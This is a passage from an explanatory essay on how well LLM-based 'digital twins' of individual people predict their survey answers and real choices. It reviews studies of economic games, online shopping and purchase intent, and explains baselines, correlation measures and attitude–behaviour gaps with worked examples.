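If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, even though the twin's answer was wrong. The researchers ran the same test on twins that knew only 14 demographic facts, on a model with no information about the person, and on random answers. The third column below divides each accuracy by 0.817, which is roughly how accurately people in the original Twin-2K-500 surveys reproduced their own earlier answers.

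| Predictor | Accuracy | Divided by 0.817 | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 77% | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 90% | 0.080 |
| Twins with demographics only | 0.746 | 91% | 0.145 |
| Twins with all earlier answers | 0.748 | 92% | 0.197 |

The full twins reach 92%, the same as at Stanford. But random answers reach 77%, and a model told nothing about anybody reaches 90%. The difference between the full twins and twins given only demographics is too small to distinguish from chance.

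It is more informative to ask how far the twins get from random answers to the level of test–retest agreement:

(0.748 − 0.629) / (0.817 − 0.629) = 0.119 / 0.188 = 63%

If the baseline is the model with no information about the person, they cover only 0.014 of the remaining 0.083, or 17%. These shares are rough because the 0.817 comes from other tasks, and nobody asked the participants the mega-study's questions twice. If their consistency on those questions were 0.78, the 63% would become 79%.

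Cautious answers also score well on this measure of accuracy. If people's answers were spread evenly along a slider, a twin that always chose the midpoint would have an accuracy of 0.75. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked for this problem in personality tests. They had GPT-4 and several smaller models read Facebook users' posts and then answer a 60-item questionnaire as those users. The models did better with people near the middle of a trait. With people at the extremes, they often stayed close to central values, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. These models are old, so their errors are poor evidence about current twins. The check is still worth making, because a low average error can hide large errors about unusual people, probably including someone like Ines, who might turn down a promotion to be at home.

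### Ranking questions and ranking people

The last column of the Columbia table shows the correlation across people, which measures how well the twins' answers to a question predict who scores higher or lower on it. The full twins averaged about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare with the correlation between height and intelligence.

Park and colleagues report far higher correlations, such as 0.86 for personality, but they calculated them differently. For each participant, they correlated the person's five trait scores with the twin's five scores, then averaged the results. This kind of correlation can be high even if the twins' scores don't distinguish one person from another.

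Suppose three people rate the importance of honesty, adventure and wealth from 1 to 7. Dana answers 7, 3 and 2, Tom answers 6, 4 and 1, and Ines answers 5, 5 and 3. The averages are 6, 4 and 2, and a simulated twin gives those three numbers for everyone. Across questions, its answers correlate 0.94 with Dana's, 0.99 with Tom's and 0.87 with Ines's, simply because they reflect people's general tendency to value honesty more than wealth. Its answers are useless for predicting differences across people, because they are the same for all three.

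In the Stanford results, the correlation for personality for twins built from interviews was 0.83 across traits within a person and 0.56 across people. For the participants' own answers two weeks apart, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.86. The correlation therefore falls much more for the twins than for the participants when it measures how well the answers distinguish individuals.

Twins can also get better at ranking people without getting closer to their answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built only from demographics answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins built from the full data answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. The result was similar for one of the real outcomes, where the full data raised the correlation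 from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Which figure matters depends on the question. A company that wants to know which customers will buy needs the correlation across people, but if it also wants to know whether they will pay $20 or $40, the predicted amounts must be accurate too.

### A predictor that has never met the person

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested how much of a twin's accuracy could come from the average answer alone. It compared language models with a simple baseline that predicts each person's answer to a question, or item, from the average of other people's answers to it. The baseline was more accurate by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 in all four public datasets, which included Twin-2K-500 and the Columbia mega-study. In Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of the participants' test–retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%.

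Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer. If the average rating for jazz is 4 and someone gives it a 6, the deviation is +2. Some of that deviation may reflect a passing mood, and some a lasting fact about the person. Twin-2K-500 can separate the two because the same people answered 49 suitable questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance in the deviations was stable. Only 6 of those 61 points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 55 were specific to the question. For example, someone might rate jazz higher than most people do but coriander lower.

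The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. So the twins miss most of the stable individual differences in people's answers, and their low scores can't mainly be due to participants answering inconsistently.

The twins do capture some real differences between people, though. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant in the mega-study with the predictions of somebody else's twin, the share of variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

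The twins also did much better on some subjects than others. They recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations through the question-specific part on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4 points on 29 questions outside that task, although people's answers were about as stable. Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the twins lacked the relevant information or failed to use it.

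A similar contrast may help explain why Stanford's correlations across people are so much higher than Columbia's. On survey questions with ordered answers, the Stanford twins with the fullest data had a correlation of 0.64 with their people, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. Part of the gap between the studies comes from Stanford's method, which estimates the correlation between underlying opinions and usually gives higher values than an ordinary correlation between coarse answers. The newer model may have helped too. But these twins also had their person's other answers to the same survey. Someone's views on several kinds of public spending are a good basis for predicting their view on another. A job offer with three nights of travel a week is much further from anything in Dana's questionnaire.

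### Reproducing an effect without knowing who shows it

A researcher may hope to save money by surveying fewer people and using twins' predictions to make up for the missing answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, call the extent to which this works statistical substitutability. A twin has it for a particular quantity, such as the effect of a message, if a researcher can use its predictions to get a valid and equally precise estimate from fewer human answers.

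A reanalysis of Twin-2K-500 covered 12 comparisons, each between two groups that had seen different versions of a question. In one, the versions described the same outcomes in different words. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins seem to have reproduced the average effect quite well. But within each group, the correlation between twins and people was 0.003, so the twins' answers didn't indicate which people would answer unusually for their group. Across the 12 comparisons, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in a task where the average effect among the twins was in the wrong direction.

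These correlations limit how much human data the twins can replace. With unlimited twin answers, the predictions can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.26 cuts the variance by 6.7%, which is worth about 7% more participants. To leave out one participant in ten without losing precision, a researcher would need a correlation above about 0.32 (a squared correlation above 0.1), which none of the 12 comparisons reached. The predictions came from an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. Wang and colleagues also tried newer models on a study of political prejudice. These improved some aspects of performance but did not reliably reduce the amount of human data needed.

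The totals, which may be all a pollster needs, also have problems. Smith and his co-authors at Pew found exaggerated group differences and near-universal answers, as one would expect from a simulation that gives each person the most likely answer for their group.

Suppose 60% of the people in one group and 40% in another favour a new tax. A simulation that makes the best guess for each person will answer "in favour" for everyone in the first group and "against" for everyone in the second. It will be right 60% of the time, which is the best anyone can do knowing only which group each person belongs to. If the groups are equally large, it will also get the national total right, at 50%. But the simulated gap between the groups will be 100 points, when the real gap is 20. If 80% of both groups supported another policy, the simulation would show everyone supporting it.

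Richer data reduces these distortions but doesn't remove them. Among the Stanford participants, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 for twins with only demographics and 0.38 for those with interviews and surveys, so even the best twins' attitudes were more predictable from their ideology than the participants' were. These twins' answers to ordered questions also had only 87% of the human spread.

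On questions that the 2022 General Social Survey had already asked, its results came closer to the participants' distribution of answers than any set of twins did. In the mega-study, the twins' average answers were typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human averages. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error to expect from polling ten people.

### How a twin can match the answers and miss the deeds

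A twin of Dana could do very well on a survey, even after we allow for all this, and still be wrong about the promotion, for several reasons that reinforce each other.

A twin can match many answers just by knowing what most people say. If nearly every parent rates family time 5 out of 5, a twin that always answers 5 will rarely be wrong. But it can't show which parents will refuse the job, which is what the employer wants to know.

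Ratings like Dana's two fives also don't show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Suppose the promotion pays $30,000 more a year and takes Dana away from home for 140 nights. She should accept if a night at home is worth less to her than $30,000/140, or about $214. Someone with the same ratings would take the job if she valued a night at home at $150 and turn it down if she valued it at $300.

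A survey score also counts every question equally. Of 150 questions, perhaps five bear closely on how Dana would balance her job against her family, while the rest cover matters such as civil liberties or confidence in banks. A twin that misses all five but matches her answers to 109 of the others scores 72.7%. If it got the five right as well, it would score 76%. That difference is about the same as the gain from adding surveys to interviews in the Stanford study, but it could determine whether the twin is useful to Dana's employer.

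The benchmark consists only of people's survey answers. A twin with a normalized accuracy of 100% matches a person's answers as well as the person does when asked again, but asking again adds little if the answers don't predict what the person does. Suppose Dana says in both waves that she never takes calls at dinner, although she takes them twice a week. A twin that answers according to her real habit would score lower on this question than one that repeats her claim. A developer who tunes a twin to maximise its survey score could therefore make it less accurate about her behaviour.

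### How little two correlations say about a third

This argument can be made exact. Take one survey question and one act, and measure three things for a large group of people: what each person says (W), what the person's twin says (S), and what the person does (D). Rescale all three to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, and b the correlation between the people's answers and their deeds. Then:

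S = aW + √(1 − a²) × e

D = bW + √(1 − b²) × f

Here e is the part of the twins' answers that has no linear relation to what people say, and f is the part of people's behaviour that their words don't predict. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with W. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over everybody gives the correlation between the twins' answers and the deeds:

correlation of S and D = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × (correlation of e and f)

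The survey score contains no information about the correlation between e and f, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The twins' correlation with the deeds can therefore lie anywhere in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a is 0.85, which would be an excellent result, and b is 0.4, about the average that reviews of attitudes and behaviour report, then ab is 0.34 and the square root is 0.48. The twins' answers could therefore have a correlation with the deeds anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.82.

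If the twins' errors are unrelated to the causes of behaviour, the expected value is 0.34, the middle of the range, and the twins predict behaviour slightly worse than people's own answers do. Values near the top require the twins' answers to differ from people's own answers in the direction of what those people do. This would happen if a twin had data on Dana's mortgage and her habit of taking calls, and both influenced its answers. Values near the bottom require errors in the opposite direction, which might happen if a model gave the most high-minded answers for the people who act on them least. Most twins are probably not close to either extreme, but the survey score doesn't show where in the range they fall.

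If a is 1, the range shrinks to the single value b. With b at 0.4, twins that matched the survey answers perfectly would therefore predict deeds with a correlation of exactly 0.4. For the same b, the twins' correlation with deeds is certain to be positive only if a exceeds about 0.92.

The 0.85 in this example is a correlation across people for a single question, so it can't be replaced with Stanford's normalized accuracy of 85%, which is a ratio of two percentages. The correlations across people in the two studies are lower, so the possible range is even wider. With Stanford's 0.64 for ordered questions, the range runs from −0.45 to 0.96. With Columbia's 0.20, it runs from −0.82 to 0.98, which covers almost every possible correlation.

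### What twins add to simpler methods

People who build twins can reasonably answer some of this by pointing out that twins distinguish between people. The average answer may be more accurate, but it gives everyone the same prediction. In the mega-study, giving twins all the earlier answers raised the correlation across people to 0.197, from 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no personal information. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes.

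Twins also need less data about the question at hand. Averages and standard statistical methods both require other people's answers to the same question, and those don't exist for a product nobody has seen yet. Park and colleagues trained one standard method, gradient-boosted decision trees, to predict each survey answer from a person's demographics and other answers. With about 840 other participants' answers to each question, the trees matched 72.6%, practically the same as the 72.8% of the fullest twins, which had seen none of those answers. The trees needed about 200 people's answers to a question to do as well as the twins that had only an interview.

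The reply is weaker when other people's answers are available. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same records used to build the twins, and trained it on other participants' answers. It explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, while the twins explained 4.4% and 5.3%. The records evidently contained more information about these people than the language models extracted.

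All these comparisons concern survey answers. For predicting behaviour, the relevant baseline is a simple forecast from past behaviour, such as assuming that patients who collected their last prescription on time will collect the next one on time too.

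## Testing the simulation against real choices

A pharmacy can test its twins without asking its patients further questions. It freezes each twin on a set date, so that the prompt contains nothing from after that date. Each twin then predicts whether its patient will collect the next prescription on time. The pharmacy stores the predictions and later compares them with its records. Collecting the tablets takes the patient time and money, so the pharmacy can see from the records what patients do when the choice has real consequences.

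For choices that leave no record, researchers can set up an incentivized choice, which has real consequences for the chooser, usually money. Dana's firm might ask whether she would cover a Friday evening for $100, for $200 and for $300, then draw one of the amounts at random and hold her to her answer for that amount. Because any answer could count, she has a reason to take each question seriously. Unlike her two fives, the lowest amount she accepts shows roughly what a free Friday evening is worth to her.

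### Four predictions to beat

The builder scores each twin's predictions against the real choices of the person it simulates, then scores four simpler predictions the same way. The first assumes that everyone makes the most common choice, the second uses only demographics, the third assumes that people repeat what they did last time, and the fourth is the person's own forecast.

The 300 invented patients from the refill pilot can illustrate the comparison. Assuming that everybody collects on time was right for 165 of them, and their own forecasts were right for 195. Suppose the other predictions do as follows:

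| Prediction | Right for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody collects | 165 of 300 | 55% |
| Based on age, sex and income | 174 of 300 | 58% |
| The patient's own forecast | 195 of 300 | 65% |
| Same as last time | 216 of 300 | 72% |
| Twin | 204 of 300 | 68% |

The pharmacy already has records that predict better than these twins and cost almost nothing to use. A company selling the twins could still truthfully say that they beat demographics by ten points.

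The twins could still be useful if they predicted when a patient was about to change. The records were wrong about the 84 patients who broke with their own pattern. Suppose the twins were right about 24 of these but wrongly predicted a change for 36 others. That would account for their total of 204 correct predictions, and this breakdown is more useful to the pharmacy than the total. The pharmacy might send a reminder to everyone whose twin predicts a lapse, because a needless reminder costs little, but it wouldn't want to order its stock based on these predictions.

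Past behaviour is hard to beat as a predictor because it already reflects much of what people leave out of interviews, such as queues, prices and their habits. The person's own forecast is also a useful baseline because most twins learn mainly from what people say. If a twin predicts less accurately than that forecast, it may cost more than asking the person one more question and give a worse answer. The twin can still help when asking is impractical, such as when a company wants to compare a thousand versions of a reminder. Published tests of simulated people seldom include either baseline, although many include predictions based on the average person or demographics.

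It is also better to ask the twin for a probability than for a yes or no. A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score:

score = (predicted probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person acts and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. A twin that gives a patient a 90% chance of collecting scores 0.01 if they collect and 0.81 if they don't. If it gives 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. On average, a twin therefore scores better if its predictions are less confident for patients who are wavering, whereas a count of correct answers ignores confidence.

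### Economic games at Stanford

The Stanford twins are the best known of those that researchers have tested on choices involving real money. Park and colleagues had participants play five short games and told them that one would determine a bonus of up to $10.

In the dictator game, a player receives $5 and decides how much to give to another participant, who has no say. The trust game has two roles. The first player receives $3 and can send any part of it to the second, who gets three times the amount sent and decides how much to return. In the public goods game, four players receive $4 each and choose how much to put into a common pot. The researchers double the pot and divide it equally, so a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in. If everybody contributes everything, each player ends up with $8, but any one player could earn more by contributing nothing. The fifth game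 is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse.

The researchers converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from the participant's choice. If someone gives $2 of the $5 and the twin predicts $1, the error is 0.2. The last column shows how well the predictions identify who gives, sends or contributes more within a game, averaged over the five games.

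| Prediction | Average error | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.39 | – |
| Average choice for everybody | 0.28 | – |
| Twins with demographics only | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Twins with a short self-description | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Twins with interviews | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Twins with interviews and surveys | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Two hours of interview and a long survey did not reduce the error. The differences between the kinds of twin were small enough to be chance, and none of the twins did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everybody. The median would be a better single guess than the average, because it gives the smallest error of this kind. Two models that the researchers trained on other participants' choices reached errors of 0.24 and 0.25 by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

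The researchers use the last row to measure consistency, but it also serves as a baseline for predicting choices from past behaviour. Someone who knew how a participant had played two weeks earlier would predict their choices with an error of 0.21. The researchers did not report how well participants could forecast their own play.

The 2024 version of the study seemed more encouraging, with a normalized correlation of 0.66 for twins built from interviews. But it found no significant difference in error between these twins and those given only demographics or a short self-description. In the November 2026 version, the same older model has an error of 0.284 with interviews, 0.304 with demographics and 0.287 with a self-description. Interviews therefore reduced error a little compared with demographics, but hardly at all compared with a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves.

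The two results are compatible because the correlation and the error measure different things. As with personality traits, the researchers calculated the correlation by comparing each person's five choices with their twin's, so twins can score well even if they don't show whether Dana is more generous than Tom. The researchers now say that this measure "largely rewards knowing which games elicit larger amounts". With the newer model, twins given demographics even score higher (0.61) than twins given interviews (0.48), despite having less information.

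Interviews carry some information about who is more generous. The correlation across people rises from 0.04 to 0.11, but that is too weak to make the predictions more accurate. Richer data also made the twins differ more from each other, raising the spread of their choices from 26% of the human spread with demographics to 55% with interviews and surveys. A twin that departs from the typical choice reduces its error only if it departs in the right direction, and with a correlation of 0.11 it will often depart in the wrong one.

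The twins also played more rationally than the participants. On average, their choices were closer to the ones that would earn the most money, and adding interviews and surveys did not measurably correct this. Reasoning models show a similar tendency when they choose between bets. In these games, the tendency makes a twin look more selfish than the person it simulates, whatever that person said in the interview about helping others.

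When the researchers moved from GPT-4o to the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, the interview twins' accuracy on the General Social Survey rose by about four points, but their error in the games stayed at 0.28. The interviews may contain too little information relevant to the games. No participant said how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases, compared with about 40% for survey questions.

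### What shoppers do next

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested whether language models could predict the actions of real online shoppers. They used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions from 3,526 people who had agreed to share their data. At each step, a model received a simplified text version of the page and all the shopper's earlier actions in that session, and had to predict the next action, which could be a click, a search or leaving the site.

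A prediction counted only if it matched the shopper's type of action and the button or product chosen, along with the exact words of any search. The best model that worked from a prompt alone, DeepSeek-R1, matched 11.86% of actions, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 11.69%. These models date from early 2025, so the figures are poor evidence of what current models can do. This also wasn't a test of digital twins in the full sense, because the models had no information about the shopper beyond the current session.

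We can work out a baseline for the 11.86% from the study's totals. The researchers did not test the first action in each session, which leaves about 199,000 actions to predict. In 27,433 of these, the shopper left without buying. A rule that always predicts "leaves the site" would therefore match about 14% of actions, if the test sessions resembled the rest. It would have scored higher than every prompted model in the main test, even though it would be useless as a simulation of a shopper because it never predicts that a shopper will look at a product.

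Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on other sessions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 4.25% to 16.67%, and to 17.26% when the training data also included another model's invented explanation for each action. Such explanations can improve predictions even if they aren't the shoppers' real reasons.

Fine-tuning helped more with predicting whether the session would end in a purchase. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the predicted purchases took place, and how many of the actual purchases the model predicted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.01%, and the fine-tuned Qwen model 33.86%. A simple baseline is useful here too. About 13.9% of sessions ended in a purchase, so a rule that always predicts "buys" is right 13.9% of the time and catches every purchase:

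F1 = 2 × 0.139 × 1 / (0.139 + 1) = 24%

The prompted models did worse than this rule, while the fine-tuned model did clearly better.

When shoppers had closed the window, the prompted models tended to carry on or buy something. They also relied on filters and kept to their first search, whereas people rarely used filters and searched repeatedly. One shopper searched for "disney gift" and then "disney gift card". The fine-tuned model predicted the second search, but Claude clicked on a gift card straight away. Lu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained and tested these models on completing tasks, and a shopper who leaves without buying anything hasn't completed one. This explanation is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it.

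The researchers repeated the test on a smaller dataset of 692 sessions from 51 people. GPT-4.1 matched 21.28% of actions, and the best fine-tuned model matched 35.14%. The fine-tuned models again did better, but the scores were about twice as high as in the Amazon data, so a percentage from one shop can't be used as a general measure of how well language models predict behaviour.

### Twins beside their own shoppers

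In the Amazon test, the model always received the shopper's real actions up to that point, so its mistakes never carried over into later steps, as they do when a twin shops alone. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 people with their twins on two shopping tasks each, using Rufus, Amazon's conversational shopping assistant. One task was to find a monitor for up to $400. The researchers gave each twin, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a description of the person's demographics, personality, shopping habits and daily routine. The twin then did the same tasks on the real website.

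People and twins had conversations of about the same length, with 1.9 and 2.1 messages per session respectively. The twins' F1 score for predicting whether people would buy was 0.9. A rule that always predicts "buys" would have scored 1, because the tasks asked people to choose something to buy and all of them did.

The twins did much worse at predicting which product their person would choose. A twin and its person picked the same one in only one session in 80 (1.3%). They also took different routes, which the number of messages alone would not show. Sun and colleagues compared their sequences of actions and found an average similarity of 0.11, where 1 means identical. The twins looked at more recommended products and asked more follow-up questions, while the people settled on something sooner.

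Matching the exact product is a very strict standard, because Amazon sells so many similar products. One participant chose a 27-inch 4K monitor from LG and the twin chose a 4K monitor from MSI, which would probably have suited the participant about as well. The researchers also didn't have anybody shop for the same thing twice, so nobody knows how often people would have matched their own choices. Still, 23% of the participants' choices were products that another participant had also chosen, so a guess based on what other people bought for the same task would probably have done better than one in 80.

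It would be fairer to score the features of the chosen product, such as its price, brand and screen size. This would also reveal more about the person, because someone who pays $80 extra for a familiar brand has made a trade-off that a twin ought to be able to predict. But a shop deciding how many LG monitors to order needs to know which exact product people will choose.

The study has two further weaknesses, which affect its results in opposite directions. The researchers built the descriptions partly from what participants did and said in the sessions the twins were supposed to predict, which should have made the twins' task easier. The purchases were also hypothetical. Participants only had to put a product in the cart, so they had no reason to worry about the $400 and might have chosen differently if they had been spending their own money.

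### What a 90% score for purchase intent means

The most impressive figure from consumer research comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, two of whom work at the toothpaste and soap maker Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys of 9,300 Americans in total. Each participant saw one idea for a personal care product and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. The researchers had language models answer as people with the same age, sex, income and other characteristics, and report that the simulated consumers reached about 90% of the highest achievable correlation with the real answers.

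When the models had to give a number, they nearly always answered 3, although most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers therefore had them reply in words, such as "I'd probably buy it", and used a second model to compare the meaning of each reply with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The closer a reply was to a statement, the more weight the statement's rating received. This produced a much more realistic spread of ratings.

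Maier and colleagues calculated the 90% by averaging the ratings for each product and correlating the simulated averages with the human ones across the 57 products. They then divided this correlation by the one between two random halves of the human participants. The result does not mean that the simulation predicted nine out of ten people's answers, let alone their purchases. Errors about individuals can cancel out in these averages, so the figure does not show whether a simulated consumer resembles a particular person.

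The division also makes the result look closer to perfect than it is, because 100% is not the real maximum. Half a survey panel gives only a noisy estimate of what people in general think of a product. If the two halves correlated at 0.64, predictions that matched every product's true average would correlate with either half at √0.64 = 0.80 and score 0.80/0.64, or 125%. A twin's accuracy on a survey can exceed 100% of its person's for much the same reason.

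Within these limits, the result is good. A standard statistical model trained on half of the surveys reached 65% on the other half, and the simulated consumers needed no such training. Removing the demographics lowered the score from 92% to 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second of the two models the researchers used, so the descriptions did contribute something. However, the researchers had tuned the reference statements by hand on these same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the method may work less well on others.

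The products in the study were only ideas, so nobody bought anything. The researchers write that simulated consumers can't fully capture what affects real purchases, such as people's budgets and the marketing they see. Among people who intend to do something for their health, nearly half typically don't do it, and people who intend to buy a new toothpaste may be no more likely to follow through. This matters for choosing between products if the proportion who follow through differs from one product to the next. Almost all of the average ratings were close to 4, so a modest difference in price or shelf position could easily reverse the order of two products with nearly equal ratings. The company could test the simulated ranking by comparing it with actual sales of the ideas it later put on the market.

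### Whether these tests are fair

The Stanford results count against any claim that a twin given someone's life story can predict their behaviour in general, since the games are behaviour too, and the participants themselves played with some consistency. Someone who builds twins might reply that economic games are artificial, because players divide a few dollars with strangers they will never meet, under rules they have just learned. A person who gives nothing in the dictator game may spend every Saturday driving a neighbour to hospital, and a twin that predicted generosity would have got something right about them. The Stanford results can't show how well the games represent conduct elsewhere.

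The better response is to use choices that people face anyway. Many studies already include such a choice but don't use it. In the Stanford study, 1,458 people had completed the interview and the first round of surveys by the recruitment firm's count, and 1,052 of them also completed the second round, for which they earned another $30. Coming back is a real decision that depends on a person's time, money and sense of obligation. Using only data from the first round, researchers could test whether twins predict who returns, as long as they kept track of who was invited.

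Another sound objection is that single acts are noisy. Suppose Dana ignores work calls on 70% of evenings and Tom on 30%, with each evening independent of the others. On any one evening, there is a 49% chance that only Dana ignores her calls, a 9% chance that only Tom does, and a 42% chance that they do the same thing. Over 20 evenings, the chance that Dana ignores calls more often than Tom rises to more than 99%. A twin that captures the difference between them may therefore look poor when tested on one evening, even if it would look excellent over a month.

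For repeated acts of the same kind, psychologists estimate the benefit with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the total = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The researchers examined a group of 200 Stanford participants more closely and found that they repeated their exact choice in a game only 53% of the time. For all participants, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.44. At that correlation, if they had played each game five times, the reliability of their totals would have been about 0.80.

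But noise explains only a small part of the twins' failure in these games. Over five rounds, the interview twins' correlation with people's choices would rise from 0.11 to about 0.15. When Park and colleagues removed the estimated noise from both the participants' and the twins' choices, the correlation was 0.19. Adding up different acts might help more, as it does with broad attitudes, because the life story a twin is built from probably reveals more about someone's general generosity than about what they will do with $5. A good test would include several acts that express the same concern and score both each act and their total.

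Adding up a person's acts works only if the acts express the same concern. Dana's evenings with the phone switched off and her weekends at the office express different concerns, and a total of both would hide the conflict that matters most for a twin of her to get right. Adding up one person's acts is also different from averaging over people. Averaging over hundreds of consumers, as the Colgate-Palmolive study did, makes the estimate for a product more reliable but doesn't make any one person easier to predict.

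The last objection is that clicks don't reliably show what a person values. A shopper may click on a jacket by mistake or because it was at the top of the page. Lu and colleagues accept that some clicks are close to random and that even the same person might not repeat them. They suggest giving partial credit for searches that mean the same thing and more weight to important actions such as purchases. A builder interested in values could go further by ignoring most clicks and concentrating on acts that required the person to give something up or that the person later had a chance to undo, such as buying a jacket and not returning it.

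But a twin should be expected to predict even trivial behaviour. Closing the browser without buying is a small act, but failing to predict it, as the prompted models did, would matter a great deal to a shop because its sales forecasts would be too high. An assistant with the same tendency might buy a jacket when its user would have decided that none of them was worth having.

A builder may get only one chance to test a twin of Dana on the promotion, since she may never be offered such a job again. Testing the twin on her other choices would help only if they involve the same conflict between work and home. The builder could instead create twins of several hundred employees before their firms offer them similar jobs, then check how accurately the twins predict who will accept. If the twins do better than both the employees' own forecasts and their records of past moves, there is some reason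 to trust the prediction about Dana.

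## Checking whether simulated words and deeds diverge as the person's do

Dana says she never takes calls at dinner but takes them about twice a week, so a faithful twin would say the same and pick up about as often. A twin that never picked up would be more consistent than Dana, and one that picked up every night would be less consistent. All three twins would get the same survey score, because they all give her answer. To find out whether a simulation has the right attitude–behaviour gap, its builder has to compare both its words and its deeds with the person's.

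### Who the thirty donors are

In a hypothetical example, a charity asks 100 people whether they would donate $20 to its winter appeal, and 80 say yes. When the appeal opens, 30 people donate, 28 of whom had said yes. Two simulations of these people, each made up of simulated twins, both match the survey's 80 yes and 20 no answers. In one, every twin does what it said it would do. In the other, exactly 30 twins donate, chosen at random.

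| | Said yes, donated | Said yes, didn't | Said no, donated | Said no, didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 28 | 52 | 2 | 18 |
| Twins that act on their words | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Twins that donate at random | 24 | 56 | 6 | 14 |

The twins that act on their words forecast 80 donors, an error the charity will notice when it counts the donations. The random twins' error is harder to detect because they get both totals right, so a builder who checked the survey and the donations separately would find nothing wrong. But 30% of these twins donate regardless of what they said, while among the real people, 35% of those who said yes donated and only 10% of those who said no did. If the charity used the simulation to decide whether to write to the 20 people who said no, it would expect 6 donations and get 2.

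Only the joint table, which counts each combination of word and deed, shows this. A sample of 100 people is just enough to detect the small difference between 28 and 24, because with random twins, 28 or more donors would be among the 80 only about 2% of the time.

Simulated twins can match the joint table exactly and still put the wrong people in each cell. Suppose the twins reproduce all four numbers, but the 28 simulated donors are a random draw from the 80 people who said yes. About 10 of those 28 will have really donated. The charity could use these twins to plan its budget but not to choose whom to call.

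Something similar has happened with real data. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in which 929 Americans played robbers choosing between two beaches. A queen announced where she had put new security. Participants estimated how likely each beach was to be guarded, then chose one to rob or gave up, and could earn a bonus depending on the result. The researchers counted a gap between belief and action whenever someone robbed the beach they thought more likely to be guarded.

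People did this in 24.7% of cases. GPT-4.1, given only each participant's demographics, did it almost every time, so its gap was about four times too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on a quarter of the participants in each version of the experiment, its rate fell to 23.8% or 24.4%, depending on how they chose those participants.

That is almost exactly the human rate, but the models apparently contradicted themselves for different reasons than people did. Wang and colleagues repeated the original study's statistical analysis on the simulated data. The human data contained 13 significant effects, such as links between people's beliefs and their choice of target. The two models with the most accurate rates reproduced 9 and 7 of these in the right direction, but also produced 6 and 4 effects that the human data did not show.

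### A model that contradicts itself

A language model's stated values can differ from its choices even when it isn't simulating anyone. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they agreed with 56 values in the context of 12 countries and 11 topics, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. GPT-4o-mini's choice contradicted its answer in about 15% of cases. Nobody asked people in those countries the same questions, so we can't tell from the 15% whether a simulated Nigerian or Canadian would be more or less consistent than a real one.

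The size of such a gap also depends on how researchers measure it. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare values in the abstract and then choose between actions in dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings of the values had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the ranking now left out comparisons on which the model had no clear preference. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. A builder who gives people a "not sure" option but makes their twins choose could therefore find a difference that comes entirely from the answer options.

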